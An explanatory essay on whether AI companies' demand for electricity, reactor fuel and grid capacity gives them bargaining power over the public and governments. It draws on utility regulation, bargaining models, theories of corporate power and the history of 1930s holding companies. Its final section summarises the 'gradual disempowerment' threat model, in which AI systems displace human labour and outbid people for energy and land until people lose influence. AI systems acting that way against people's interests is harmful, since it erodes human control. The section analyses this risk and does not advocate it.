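# Energy, Nuclear Material and Critical Infrastructure in the Hands of a Few AI Companies: Does Bargaining Power Shift?

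## Who controls electricity and reactor fuel, and what gives a side bargaining power

A few AI companies, meaning firms that develop the leading AI models or build and run the data centres for them, are now among the largest new buyers of electricity. The biggest data centre operators, known as hyperscalers, are chiefly Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta. Since 2024 they have signed long contracts for nuclear power and invested in companies that design reactors. *Beyond the Hype* (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026) catalogues these deals. Some of the same firms run cloud computing services on which governments depend. This raises the question of whether the public and nation-states lose bargaining power, the ability to get better terms from another party, when a few companies hold so much of what everyone needs.

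Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States. Its electricity system is unusual in combining private owners, public regulators and authority split between the federal government and the states, so a finding from Pennsylvania may not hold in France or Saudi Arabia.

### Demand, money and delay

The question arose because companies can build data centres faster than anyone can build the power plants and lines to supply them. A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, and equals a draw of one megawatt for one hour. A data centre that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876,000 MWh in a year (100 times 8,760 hours). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh. Households pay mostly for energy, but disputes over data centres are more often about power, because a grid needs enough plants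 and wires for its hour of highest demand, and annual energy use doesn't show whether it has them.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17 per cent in a year, and projects that their use will roughly double to 950 TWh by 2030. The 2025 figure was about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). In the United States, data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, about 4.4 per cent of national consumption, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That figure is surely too low for today, because the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) puts growth in total US consumption at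 close to 2 per cent this year, with data centres among the main causes.

These shares are modest, but the strain is local. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom, and in some fast-growing markets the planned data centres would need more than today's entire peak load. Both figures are from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, as reported by the Chinese news outlet 金融界 in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). If those projects ran at full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, nearly as much as every data centre in the world used in 2025. They will use less than that, at least at first. The IEA points out that operators often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need and add servers over time, and not every planned project goes ahead.

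The spending is easier to measure because the companies report it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four hyperscalers' guidance on capital spending for 2026 and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) breaks the upper estimates down by firm: $220 billion for Amazon, $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and $145 billion for Meta. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, may add $88 billion, bringing the total to $828 billion. Most of this goes to chips, buildings and other equipment, and only part to electricity supply.

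A company with such a budget can outbid most other buyers of land or turbines, but it is also under pressure. Four of the five firms, all but Microsoft, spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and a data centre earns nothing without power. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply, and attributed part of a shortfall in the company's spending to outside suppliers delivering capacity late (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

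Heavy equipment and permits cause much of the delay. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the bottlenecks for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines on a scale that runs to six years. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025. In the United States, long power lines can take even longer. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) cites TransWest Express, a 732-mile line to carry Wyoming wind power to the Southwest, which took more than 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. China finished a 1,287-mile line from Sichuan to Jiangsu in under three years.

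### Who decides what

A company that wants 300 MW for a new data centre in Ohio has to deal with several bodies, none of which can give it everything it needs.

The local utility owns the wires. In most of the country it has an exclusive territory, and in return it must by law serve the customers there at prices a regulator approves. In many states it also owns the power plants. In others, including Ohio and Pennsylvania, most plants belong to separate generating companies such as Constellation, Talen and Vistra, which sell their output in a wholesale market. Most states require utilities to file a public plan every two or three years for how they will meet demand, usually over the next 20 years, and new demand that arrives faster than that cycle causes difficulties for everyone involved.

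A state commission regulates the utility. It sets retail charges and decides which of the utility's investments households and businesses must pay for through those charges. Utilities earn an approved return on the capital they invest, so they have a reason to welcome a customer that needs a lot of new equipment. The commission can set special terms for large loads, which US proposals often define as 20 MW or more. County and city governments decide whether a data centre can be built on the land.

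In much of the country, a grid operator, rather than the individual utility, balances supply and demand across a region and runs its wholesale electricity markets. The largest is PJM, which operates in thirteen states and the District of Columbia. PJM owns no power plants or transmission lines, but it manages the queue of new plants waiting to connect to the grid. It also holds a capacity auction, in which plant owners earn money by promising that their plants will be available in a future year. The auction results affect electricity bills across the region. Most of the Southeast has no such operator, and utilities there balance supply and demand themselves.

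The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. Most of Texas has its own grid and falls outside that authority. FERC can reject supply deals, but this power has limits. In November 2024 it rejected a plan to supply an Amazon data centre directly from Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant next door, an arrangement known as co-location, because the agreement did not protect other ratepayers well enough from a shift in costs. Amazon and Talen then changed the deal so that the power would travel over the ordinary grid. Pendleton and Schuessler explain that this version did not need FERC's approval. The refusal presumably changed who pays for the wires, but Amazon still got a contract for up to 1.9 GW.

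This division of authority both strengthens and weakens the public's bargaining position. Any one refusal can stop a company that needs five approvals. But nobody negotiates for the public as a whole, and a utility or county may make a concession that harms people it does not represent.

The state has firmer control over reactors. Nobody in the United States may operate a commercial reactor or possess its fuel without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a licence holder may transfer the fuel only to someone else authorised to hold it. Until 1964 the federal government also owned all "special nuclear material" in the country (plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotopes that sustain a chain reaction) and leased fuel to the companies that ran reactors. Congress then allowed private ownership, and today the utilities own the uranium in their plants. The Department of Energy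 still owns the military stocks, including the surplus plutonium that is now the subject of a separate dispute. Several new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, and in 2025 the department began allocating some from its own stock to newcomers. In Europe, under the Euratom Treaty, special fissile material formally belongs to the European Atomic Energy Community, and operators have a right to use and consume it.

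Energy can be "public" through ownership, regulation or a shared grid. The federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, many cities own their utilities, and cooperatives belong to their customers, but investor-owned utilities serve most Americans and private companies own most reactors. A private business can also be "affected with a public interest", as the Supreme Court put it in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), so that the state may regulate its prices. That case was about grain warehouses, and lawmakers later applied the same reasoning to electricity. Everyone on a grid also shares the same wires and reserve of spare capacity, so one very large customer can change the price and reliability of supply for people who have no dealings with it. People who say that AI companies are taking public energy usually mean this shared system rather than a publicly owned plant, so their complaint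 can be sound even where every plant involved has always been private.

### Four kinds of control

"Control" of a power supply can mean at least four things, and much of the argument about AI companies arises because people switch between these meanings.

Ownership gives the most control over a plant. The owner decides when it runs, when it closes and who can buy it, within the limits of its licence. The owner also takes on the construction risk and, with a reactor, responsibility for the waste. Microsoft said in 2024 that it did not intend to own generating assets.

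A long-term contract gives narrower control. The usual form is a power purchase agreement, in which a buyer commits for years to buy a plant's electricity, or the credits attached to it, on agreed terms. Such a contract can determine whether a plant stays open without giving the buyer any say over how it runs. Meta's agreement for the Clinton reactor in Illinois helped keep the plant open, but the electricity still goes to the regional market and Meta receives only the clean-energy credits.

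Priority of access concerns who gets connected to the grid first and who loses supply first in a shortage. A company can have it without owning or buying a power plant. Grid operators can also trade one kind of priority for the other. The IEA suggests offering data centres a faster connection if they agree to cut their consumption when the grid is under stress.

The ability to block others is the hardest kind of bargaining power to see. A company that holds the last spare capacity at a substation, or a manufacturer's next three years of turbines, can keep a steelworks or a rival data centre waiting without using any electricity, even if it doesn't intend to block anyone. Rights over unbuilt plants can also block others, though if the plants would never be built without the company's backing, it is hard to say that anyone else has lost them.

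### Monopoly, monopsony and concentration

Strictly, a monopoly is a market with one seller. The hyperscalers, which critics often call a monopoly, are several companies that compete hard with one another and mainly buy electricity rather than sell it. The local utility comes closest to being a monopolist, because the law gives it an exclusive territory.

A monopsony, a market with one buyer, is harmful because the buyer can hold the price down by buying less. Suppose a buyer can get 10 units at $50 each, but must pay $52 for every unit to get an eleventh. The bill rises from $500 to $572, so the extra unit costs $72, and a lone buyer has reason to stop at ten. When there are many buyers, each ignores its own small effect on the price, and together they buy the eleventh unit. Hyperscalers are currently pushing prices up instead, by bidding against each other for scarce supply. This helps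 the owners of power plants and hurts other customers, and breaking up the hyperscalers would do little to change it.

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500 (four times 25 squared). The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If the five firms were the whole market, their expected capital spending for 2026, at the upper estimates, would give them shares of 26.6, 24.8, 20.5, 17.5 and 10.6 per cent, and an index of about 2,160.

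That high figure depends almost entirely on what counts as the market. Leaving out every other firm that builds data centres pushes it up. If the market is all electricity purchases worldwide, even a single company that ran every data centre on earth would add only about 3 points to the index (its 1.7 per cent share, squared). At a small utility where one data centre takes 40 per cent of the load, that customer alone adds 1,600 points. Of the three figures, the local one has the most to do with bargaining over electricity, because there one very large buyer faces the only legal seller. Economists call this bilateral monopoly. Competition no longer settles the price, so the two sides have to bargain.

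### A model of the bargain

The standard way to think about such a bargain goes back to the mathematician John Nash in 1950. Suppose that a deal between a firm and the public is worth V in total. If there is no deal, each side falls back on its outside option, what it would have without an agreement: dF for the firm and dP for the public. Neither will accept less than that. What remains to share is the surplus, V − dF − dP, and if the two sides have equal bargaining weight they split it in half. The firm gets

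dF + (V − dF − dP)/2

and the public gets dP plus the same half.

In this example, a deal between the firm and the public is worth 100 in total (V), and the public gets 10 without one (dP). The firm's next-best site, in another state, is worth 60 to it. This leaves a surplus of 30, which the two sides split equally, so the firm gets 75 and the public 25. If the firm could build its own power plant and this raised its outside option to 80, it would get 85 and the public 15. If neighbouring regions instead agreed not to undercut one another and the firm's outside option fell to 30, the firm would get 60 and the public 40.

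| Situation | dF | Surplus | Firm gets | Public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm can go to another region | 60 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| The firm can build its own power plant | 80 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| Regions act together | 30 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

V stays at 100 throughout. The firm gains from being able to build the plant, even if it never does, provided the other side believes it could. The other side has some reason to believe this. Developers are pushing ahead with on-site gas plants in the United States, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly there. But to get a reliable supply off the grid, a company has to build 30 to 70 per cent more generation than it needs, and it waits for the same scarce turbines as everyone else. Most data centre operators would rather have a grid connection. So the jump from 60 to 80 is probably too large for most firms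 today.

The public's outside option matters just as much. If another use for the site and the power raises a region's dP from 10 to 30, the public gets 35 instead of 25, with dF at 60. Of the kinds of control described above, owning a power plant raises dF, while tying up the last capacity at a substation lowers dP, because the region has one fewer customer to turn to.

The assumption of equal weights is shaky, because a side that loses more by waiting usually settles for less, and a company with idle chips loses a lot by waiting. If the firm could claim only a third of the surplus in the first case, it would get 70 and the public 30. Economists also disagree about how outside options work. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), showed that if the sides trade offers back and forth, and each can walk away but gains nothing while talks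 continue, an outside option matters only when it is worth more than its holder would get without it. Two equally patient sides would then split 100 equally. An outside option of 30 would change nothing, one of 60 would get the firm 60, and one of 80 would get it 80. A firm that can build its own plant still does better in this version. Regional cooperation helps the public less, since it cannot push the firm below 50.

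Both versions leave out a lot, including the people outside the negotiation. If the deal in the first row also leaves households in the next state worse off by 20, the parties still split their 100 the same way, but the deal is worth only 80 to everyone together. If that outside loss exceeds 30, which is the whole surplus, the deal does more harm than good, but the two parties will still sign it.

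The public, too, is made up of several parties. Its gain of 25 might be a gain of 40 for the utility and the county treasury and a loss of 15 for ratepayers, who take no part in the negotiations.

Lobbying happens before bargaining starts and changes the numbers that go into it. A company that persuades a legislature to exempt on-site plants from review has raised its dF without making the county an offer. Political scientists also describe structural power, the influence a firm has because officials fear losing its investment, even when the firm asks for nothing. In the model, this would appear as a mistake or a worry about dP. If officials believe they would get 0 without a deal when they would actually get 10, the firm gets 80.

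The largest omission is that a government has powers that other parties to a contract lack. It can tax the firm afterwards, change the licensing rules, or order a supplier to serve someone else first, though how freely it can do so varies a great deal between countries. Kalra and colleagues write that when China built its west-to-east power lines, the central government compelled eastern provinces to take the electricity, regardless of what it cost there or whether the local utilities wanted it.

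## The view that energy control gives AI companies power over the public

Critics of the AI industry argue that if a few firms pay for much of the new electricity supply, those firms will end up deciding who gets it and on what terms. They draw on older theories of business power from economics, political science and law, though most of these theories have little to do with electricity. The theories also differ about how the power works, and each explanation needs its own evidence. A company might turn its profits into political influence, officials might give it what it wants because they fear losing its investment, or it might come to own something people cannot do without.

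### Turning market power into political power

The economist Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, describes a loop that he calls the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ran Florence. It goes roughly like this:

1. A firm with market power can influence government more effectively than a firm without it.
2. It also has more reason to try, because it has profits that a government could take away.
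3. Political influence helps the firm to block competitors and keep its market power.
4. So unless something interrupts them, market power and political power grow together.

The first premise doesn't depend on large donations. By Zingales's figures, Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, about 0.02 per cent of its revenue. He thinks much of a firm's influence comes from unspoken promises, such as a good job for an official who leaves office. Such a promise is worth something only if the firm lasts long enough to keep it. It is worth more if the official's profession has few other employers (his example is nuclear engineers), and still more if the firm can tie its interests to a noble cause.

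AI companies fit this description well. They are rich, they are paying for much of the new work in reactor design, and they can present their need for electricity as a matter of national leadership. Zingales also argues that companies that compete with one another, as the hyperscalers do, can still have political influence. The main employer in a town has influence there, he writes, even if it sells its products in a competitive market elsewhere. A data centre employs few people once it is running, so its influence over a county would have to come mainly from the taxes it pays.

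The second premise applies to the grid. Zingales argues that firms have most to fear from governments when they owe their position to arriving first, because society would lose little by taking that position away. An early place in the queue for a grid connection is an advantage of this kind.

The third premise is harder to apply, because a low electricity rate for data centres helps every company that builds them, including newcomers. To complete the loop, a company would need favours that keep rivals out. A rule that gave faster grid connections to firms with their own power plants might do this, since only the richest firms could use it.

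Zingales cites the East India Company, which received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600 and kept part of it for 233 years. For modern evidence, he cites a finding that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) objects that he overlooks the opposite danger, that a government will control companies in practice without owning them. Zingales does, however, discuss states strong enough to seize what firms earn, and his ideal is a balance between states and firms.

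### Investment that officials fear to lose

The theory behind structural power comes from *Politics and Markets* (1977) by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. It comes down to a short argument:

1. Private firms decide where to invest, and a government in a market economy can encourage them but usually cannot order them.
2. Those decisions determine which places gain jobs and tax revenue.
3. Voters blame officials when jobs and revenue disappear.
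4. So officials favour policies that they expect investors to like, whether or not an investor has asked.

A review in The New York Review of Books explained what was new in this theory. Many political scientists had treated business as one interest group among many, alongside unions and churches, but business, unlike a union, can cause a recession by delaying investment. The political science site Good Authority gives the example of the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg, who warned before an election that entrepreneurs might leave the country. Hans Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the theory to Tesla's factory in Brandenburg, where a social democratic government had to deal with Elon Musk. Brandenburg's position closely resembles that of a region that wants a data centre.

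*The Secret to Corporate Power* (YES! Magazine, 2020) distinguishes ordinary disinvestment, such as a carmaker's cuts when sales fall, from a "capital strike", in which firms withhold money and promise to invest if the government changes a policy. A company that cancels a data centre because its chips are late is making a business decision rather than exercising power. If it tells a governor that it will build once the legislature exempts its servers from sales tax, it is making a threat. Its power is structural when the governor drafts the exemption without being asked.

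The clearest American evidence is of companies making threats. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reported in 2025 that Meta's $10 billion campus in Louisiana was a "non-starter" without a sales tax exemption for servers and equipment. Indiana's exemption may be closer to structural power, unless companies asked for it. The state passed it in 2019, before the AI boom. It covers electricity as well as equipment and can last 50 years. A 1,000 MW data centre there would spend about $493 million a year on electricity, so at Indiana's 7 per cent sales tax rate the state would give up about $34 million a year, or $1.7 billion over 50 years.

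AI Now also reports evidence against its own case. The Microsoft executive in charge of choosing sites said he could not think of a site where tax incentives had decided the choice. Few states combine low costs, a suitable climate and a low risk of natural disasters, and AI Now concludes that states have much more bargaining power than they use. In the bargaining model above, officials who overrate the firm's next-best site concede more than they need to, and better information might be enough to prevent those excess concessions.

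Thomas Paster, in *Theory*, a chapter on business and social policy, raises the more general difficulty of explaining how capitalist countries came to adopt costly social benefits and rights for workers if employers have so much structural power. Presumably that power varies in strength. County officials have more to fear when only one company is interested than when five are, and the national shortage of sites with available electricity should make them braver than Lindblom would have expected.

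### What critics of the industry say about energy

AI Now argues that the companies are embedding themselves across the whole energy supply chain. They buy electricity and invest in new sources of it, as Google has in the geothermal firm Fervo. They also sell tools for running the grid. Alphabet's Tapestry software helps grid operators map and manage their networks, and utilities can use its Nest thermostats to reduce customers' demand at busy times. A grid operator that relied on software like Tapestry would depend on one of its largest customers. AI Now gives no example of a company misusing that position.

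The best political example for this view is Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. In January 2025 legislators from both parties proposed several bills on oversight, transparency and the allocation of costs. A political action committee connected to the industry's lobbying group gave state lawmakers more than $100,000. All but one of the bills failed, and the governor vetoed the other, which would only have allowed studies of the effects on water and farmland. The small sum fits Zingales's account. But the legislators also had tax revenue to protect, as Lindblom would predict, and the outcome alone does not show whether the donations or the revenue mattered more. Lobbying also does not always work. Later that year, Oregon passed a law that put data centres in a separate class of electricity customer, despite the companies' opposition.

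The AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power*, a 2026 guide for policymakers, extends the argument to elections and to the state commissions that regulate utilities. Its main examples involve utilities and investors rather than AI companies. Dominion Energy, a utility, spent $650,000 on a candidate for attorney general in Virginia. The investment firm Blackstone is trying to buy the parent of a Texas utility, and Minnesota's commission approved the $6.2 billion sale of another utility's parent to a BlackRock subsidiary and a Canadian pension investor. These examples support the claim that large investors want influence over electricity, but they are weak evidence about AI companies.

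In *Why are Tech Oligarchs So Obsessed with Energy* (2025), Tamara Kneese of the research institute Data & Society makes an argument about democracy. It starts from a statement to the US Senate by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy. If Altman is right, AI companies will want as much energy as they can get. Kneese objects that, even if household bills never rose, a handful of people would then decide where the world's energy goes, and asks why it should run data centres when it could cool homes.

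Kneese's evidence is uneven. The gas turbines near homes in Memphis, which power the data centre for xAI's model Grok, are a direct example of a company imposing its energy choices on its neighbours. The 16 federal sites that the Department of Energy identified for data centres are a weaker example, because the government chose to offer them and can set the terms. Kneese also treats Altman's personal investments as if they were the industry's, and confuses Oklo, which designs fission reactors, with companies working on fusion. The article ends with the fair point that the industry's attempts to escape state and local government show how much power those governments still have, which limits the rest of the argument.

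*Towards Energy Domination by the GAFAM?* (2025), from the French international affairs institute IRIS, describes a possible future in which Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft (the GAFAM) produce their own energy. They would build reactors for their own use, some on "digital islands" with no connection to the public grid. They would sell their surplus to businesses and even to states that were short of electricity, and attach conditions to the supply.

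IRIS calls this scenario hypothetical, but it is the version of the view in which an AI company could most plainly cut off other people's electricity, because it would be the seller. To sell electricity, the company would need a surplus, but AI companies are currently short of power. It would also need power lines to reach customers, since a plant with no grid connection cannot sell to anyone off-site. In most US states, a company that sold electricity directly to households would become a regulated utility. A small country with few other suppliers would have more reason to worry.

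### Public utility law and its remedies

*From Private Bads to Public Goods* (Rahman and Teachout, 2020) argues that whoever controls access to something essential has arbitrary power over the people who need it, even if the owner behaves well. Public utility law developed to limit such power in railways, water, telegraphs and electricity.

Rahman's *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (2018) proposes a test for which goods deserve this treatment. In a fuller version quoted by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the good must favour large-scale production, many other activities must depend on it, and people who lose access must become vulnerable to exploitation. Electricity clearly meets these criteria, but the test applies to providers, and an AI company that buys electricity is a user, like a household. Cloud computing is a stronger candidate for an essential good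 that AI companies provide.

Most legal writing on AI focuses on companies' power over the public. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, with no layer for energy. It uses electricity as a comparison to explain how cloud computing could become a basic service open to every kind of use. Its remedies come from utility law, and each has a different effect when applied to energy.

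One option is to separate businesses. A 1906 Act stopped American railways from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own freight. Such a rule is easy to enforce, because a firm either owns the other business or does not. AI Now's guide suggests applying it to energy by preventing large technology firms from owning both energy companies and data centres. This would prevent the future that IRIS describes. It might also push companies that would have built their own power supply back onto the shared grid.

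Another is a duty to serve all customers on equal terms at published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman would impose it on cloud providers, but they warn that it is harder to police because customers may be afraid to complain about a firm they depend on. Electric utilities already have a duty to serve, which helps AI companies because a utility cannot easily turn away a customer that wants 300 MW.

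Public ownership is the most ambitious remedy. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public cloud service to compete with the private ones. For electricity, AI Now supports campaigns for public power and cites figures showing that residential rates over three years rose faster than inflation at investor-owned utilities and more slowly at publicly owned ones. Public utilities often have cheaper finance and access to federal hydropower, which may explain part of the difference. Sandeep Vaheesan's book argues for democratic control of the power industry, but a reviewer in American Affairs objects that such control would mostly suit people who enjoy stakeholder meetings. Even under public ownership, a city would still have to bargain with data centres.

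AI Now's more modest proposal is to pay public-interest groups to take part in hearings on electricity rates. Twenty states have authorised such payments, and by 2025 California's programme had awarded more than $3 million to 14 participants. Paying these groups would help ratepayers whichever theory of corporate power is right.

These writers don't all share the same concerns. Some legal scholars write about electricity with no interest in AI. For example, in *Public Utility and the Low-Carbon Future*, Boyd (2014) calls for a broader idea of the public utility in order to cut emissions.

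| Author | Main subject | Place of energy in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Zingales | Large firms in general | Incidental |
| Lindblom | Business investment in general | None |
| AI Now Institute | The AI industry and its supply chain | One input among several |
| Kneese | Energy, land and democracy | Central |
| IRIS | Technology firms as energy producers | Central |
| Rahman and Teachout | Information platforms | A historical precedent |
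| Narechania and Sitaraman | Chips, cloud, models and applications | A comparison |
| Boyd | Electricity and climate policy | Central, but without AI |

### The electricity holding companies and the Act of 1935

The United States has already had a long fight over private control of electricity. In 1920 it had about 6,500 private electric systems, according to *Electricity Restructuring Background*, a report for Congress (Abel, 1999). Holding companies, which own shares in other companies, then bought them up. By 1932 three groups controlled 45 per cent of the electricity generated in the country. The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* names them as J.P. Morgan's United Corporation, Samuel Insull's empire, and Electric Bond and Share.

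They did this with little money by stacking companies on top of one another, sometimes ten layers deep. Suppose half the shares are enough to control a company, and a utility's shares are worth $100 million. A holding company buys half of them for $50 million. A second buys half of the first for $25 million, a third buys half of the second for $12.5 million, and a fourth buys half of the third for $6.25 million. An investor who buys half of the fourth for about $3.1 million then controls the utility.

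The parents then charged their own utilities inflated prices for construction, fuel and billing, and the utilities passed these on to customers. Most states had a utility commission, but none could control a group that operated in many states. According to the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*, Insull chaired boards that controlled utilities in 32 states, and the groups spent freely to influence governments and newspapers. After the crash of 1929, many of the groups failed because of their debts. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 holding companies with $1.7 billion in securities went into bankruptcy or receivership.

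In the *Public Utility Act of 1935*, the U.S. Congress concluded that the holding companies' activities were "not susceptible of effective control by any State". The part of the law known as the Public Utility Holding Company Act required any company with 10 per cent of a utility's voting shares to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), unless exempt. A "death sentence" clause abolished holding companies more than two levels above the utilities they controlled. Those that remained could generally own only one connected system and closely related businesses, and their utilities could not lend them money. Abel reports that 2,419 companies came under the SEC's authority between 1938 and 1962, and that 928 were subject to divestiture.

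The SEC itself recommended repeal in 1982. Supporters of repeal argued that the law had achieved its purpose and now discouraged competition. Opponents feared that companies would again use regulated customers to subsidise their other businesses, and that states could not stop them. The repeal took effect in 2006 (Bily, 2022, *Public Utilities Act*).

Parts of this history apply to the AI companies. They too operate across many states, while each state commission sees only its own part. AI Now complains that they finance data centres through separate legal entities that keep debt off their balance sheets, which resembles the corporate layering of the 1920s. There is also the same worry that customers of regulated utilities will pay for someone else's business.

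But the holding companies owned the utilities that sold electricity. When Insull's group overcharged a utility, the same people controlled both the buyer and the seller, and they gained when households paid more. An AI company usually buys from a utility it doesn't own, so although it may get too low a price, it has to negotiate that price with another company.

The wording of the 1935 Act reflects this difference. It defined an electric utility as a company that produced, transmitted or distributed electricity for sale. The SEC had to exempt a firm that was mainly in another business and sold too little electricity to matter, and it could also exempt some plants that supplied a manufacturer's own factories. The law would probably not have covered an AI company with a gas plant supplying its own data centre, but it would have covered one that sold power widely, as IRIS imagines.

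### Whether buying electricity gives power over other people

Each of these arguments includes an inference from what the companies buy or build to what they can make other people do. This is the weakest step, because even a very large customer can be vulnerable to its suppliers. Aluminium smelters were for decades among the biggest users of electricity in the Pacific Northwest, and most closed after power prices jumped in 2000 and 2001.

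In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) argues that controlling an input gives leverage when nobody else can supply it. Electricity is an input to AI, so by this reasoning the owners of power plants and wires have leverage over AI companies. The companies gain leverage over the public only where they tie up something that other customers cannot replace. Akimitsu also repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that high concentration may simply mean that efficient firms have won customers.

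Large purchases can still create bargaining power if they make one side much more dependent than the other. Suppose a company has 50 data centres of equal size, and one takes 40 per cent of the electricity sold by a small utility. If a dispute leads the data centre to close, the company loses 2 per cent of its capacity and the utility loses 40 per cent of its sales.

The balance of bargaining power also changes over time. Zingales notes that a buyer and seller may have many alternatives before they sign a contract and very few once they have spent money they cannot recover. An AI company can go elsewhere before construction, but afterwards it may have put $1.4 billion into a 100 MW site, while the utility has paid for new lines and plants. AI Now reports that contracts commit large customers for only about two years on average, which leaves the utility at serious risk of not recovering its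 costs. A 20-year commitment would put much more of that risk on the company, even if it bought the same amount of electricity.

Some claims about corporate power are also difficult to disprove. Zingales suggests that business can punish officials by shutting them out of later careers, and that the rarity of such punishment proves how well the threat works, but it would be just as rare if there were no threat. Comparing electricity customers would be more informative. A steelworks that cannot move may use as much power as a data centre that could have been built in five other states. If the data centre regularly gets better terms, its advantage probably comes from being able to go elsewhere. If both get the same terms, the size of their demand is the more likely explanation.

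## The view that concentrated energy and computing could lead to catastrophe

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI worry that a few companies or officials could use it to gain so much power that nobody else could take it back. These researchers focus mostly on control of the AI systems themselves and usually mention energy only as something those systems consume.

How bad a disaster is doesn't determine whether people can recover from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but people can eventually recover, and existential when they never can. By these definitions, a dictatorship that ruled a billion people for 20 years would be catastrophic, and a worldwide one that nobody could ever remove would be existential.

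### Corporate power as a risk factor

An early version of the argument needs no advanced AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the idea of a risk factor: something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people worse at responding to one, without being a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. Their argument about companies runs roughly as follows:

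1. A few technology companies that rely on AI have become very rich and provide services that much of the public uses every day.
2. Their wealth and reach make them hard for states to regulate, and may give them more power to lobby.
3. Lobbying, and political quarrels over how to regulate the companies, make governments worse at reaching decisions.
4. Governments that decide badly cope worse with pandemics, nuclear tensions and other dangers that could end in catastrophe.

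The evidence for the second step includes a 2021 dispute in Australia. The government proposed a law to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides then reached an agreement, and parliament passed an amended law. So the companies put real pressure on a medium-sized country but couldn't stop it from legislating.

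Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also compare Alphabet's annual revenue of $183 billion with countries' GDP and rank the company 54th. This overstates Alphabet's relative size, because revenue includes the cost of what a company buys from other businesses, while GDP counts only the value added within a country.

The last two steps get much less support. In the article's causal diagram, relations between states and companies lead to existential risk only through bad political decisions. Rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of risk, and the article tentatively treats it as the more important subject for research.

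This account of corporate power does not include physical resources. The article discusses energy only as a climate issue, citing an estimate that training a single language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A company that lobbied for cheap electricity or lighter review of its power plants would fit the four steps, but the steps are not specific to AI or energy and would also fit a tobacco company.

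### States that need their citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the question of why governments serve their citizens at all. Elections are part of the answer. The other part is that states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and armies, and mostly obey the law without being forced. The argument then goes like this:

1. States serve people partly because they depend on people's work, money and cooperation.
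2. AI could come to do most of that work, including administration and policing.
3. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits and had automated security forces would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Strikes and protests would lose their force.
4. Companies and states that insisted on keeping humans in charge would fall behind competitors that did not, so few would hold out.
5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one makes it harder to defend in the others. Eventually people could not recover it.

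Nobody has to plan any of this, and every AI system involved could be doing what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Its government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to listen to taxpayers. But many of these governments took over the oil companies. Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976, and Saudi Arabia fully owned Aramco by 1980. The public in such countries lost influence while the state gained power over the companies. If AI followed the same pattern, gradual disempowerment could happen even where governments kept more bargaining power than AI companies.

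Most rich countries are still far from this condition. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of federal revenue in 2024, while taxes on all corporations supplied about 11 per cent.

Physical resources matter more in this argument than in the one about lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew. Businesses might also stop maintaining supply chains that people need, because serving AI would pay better.

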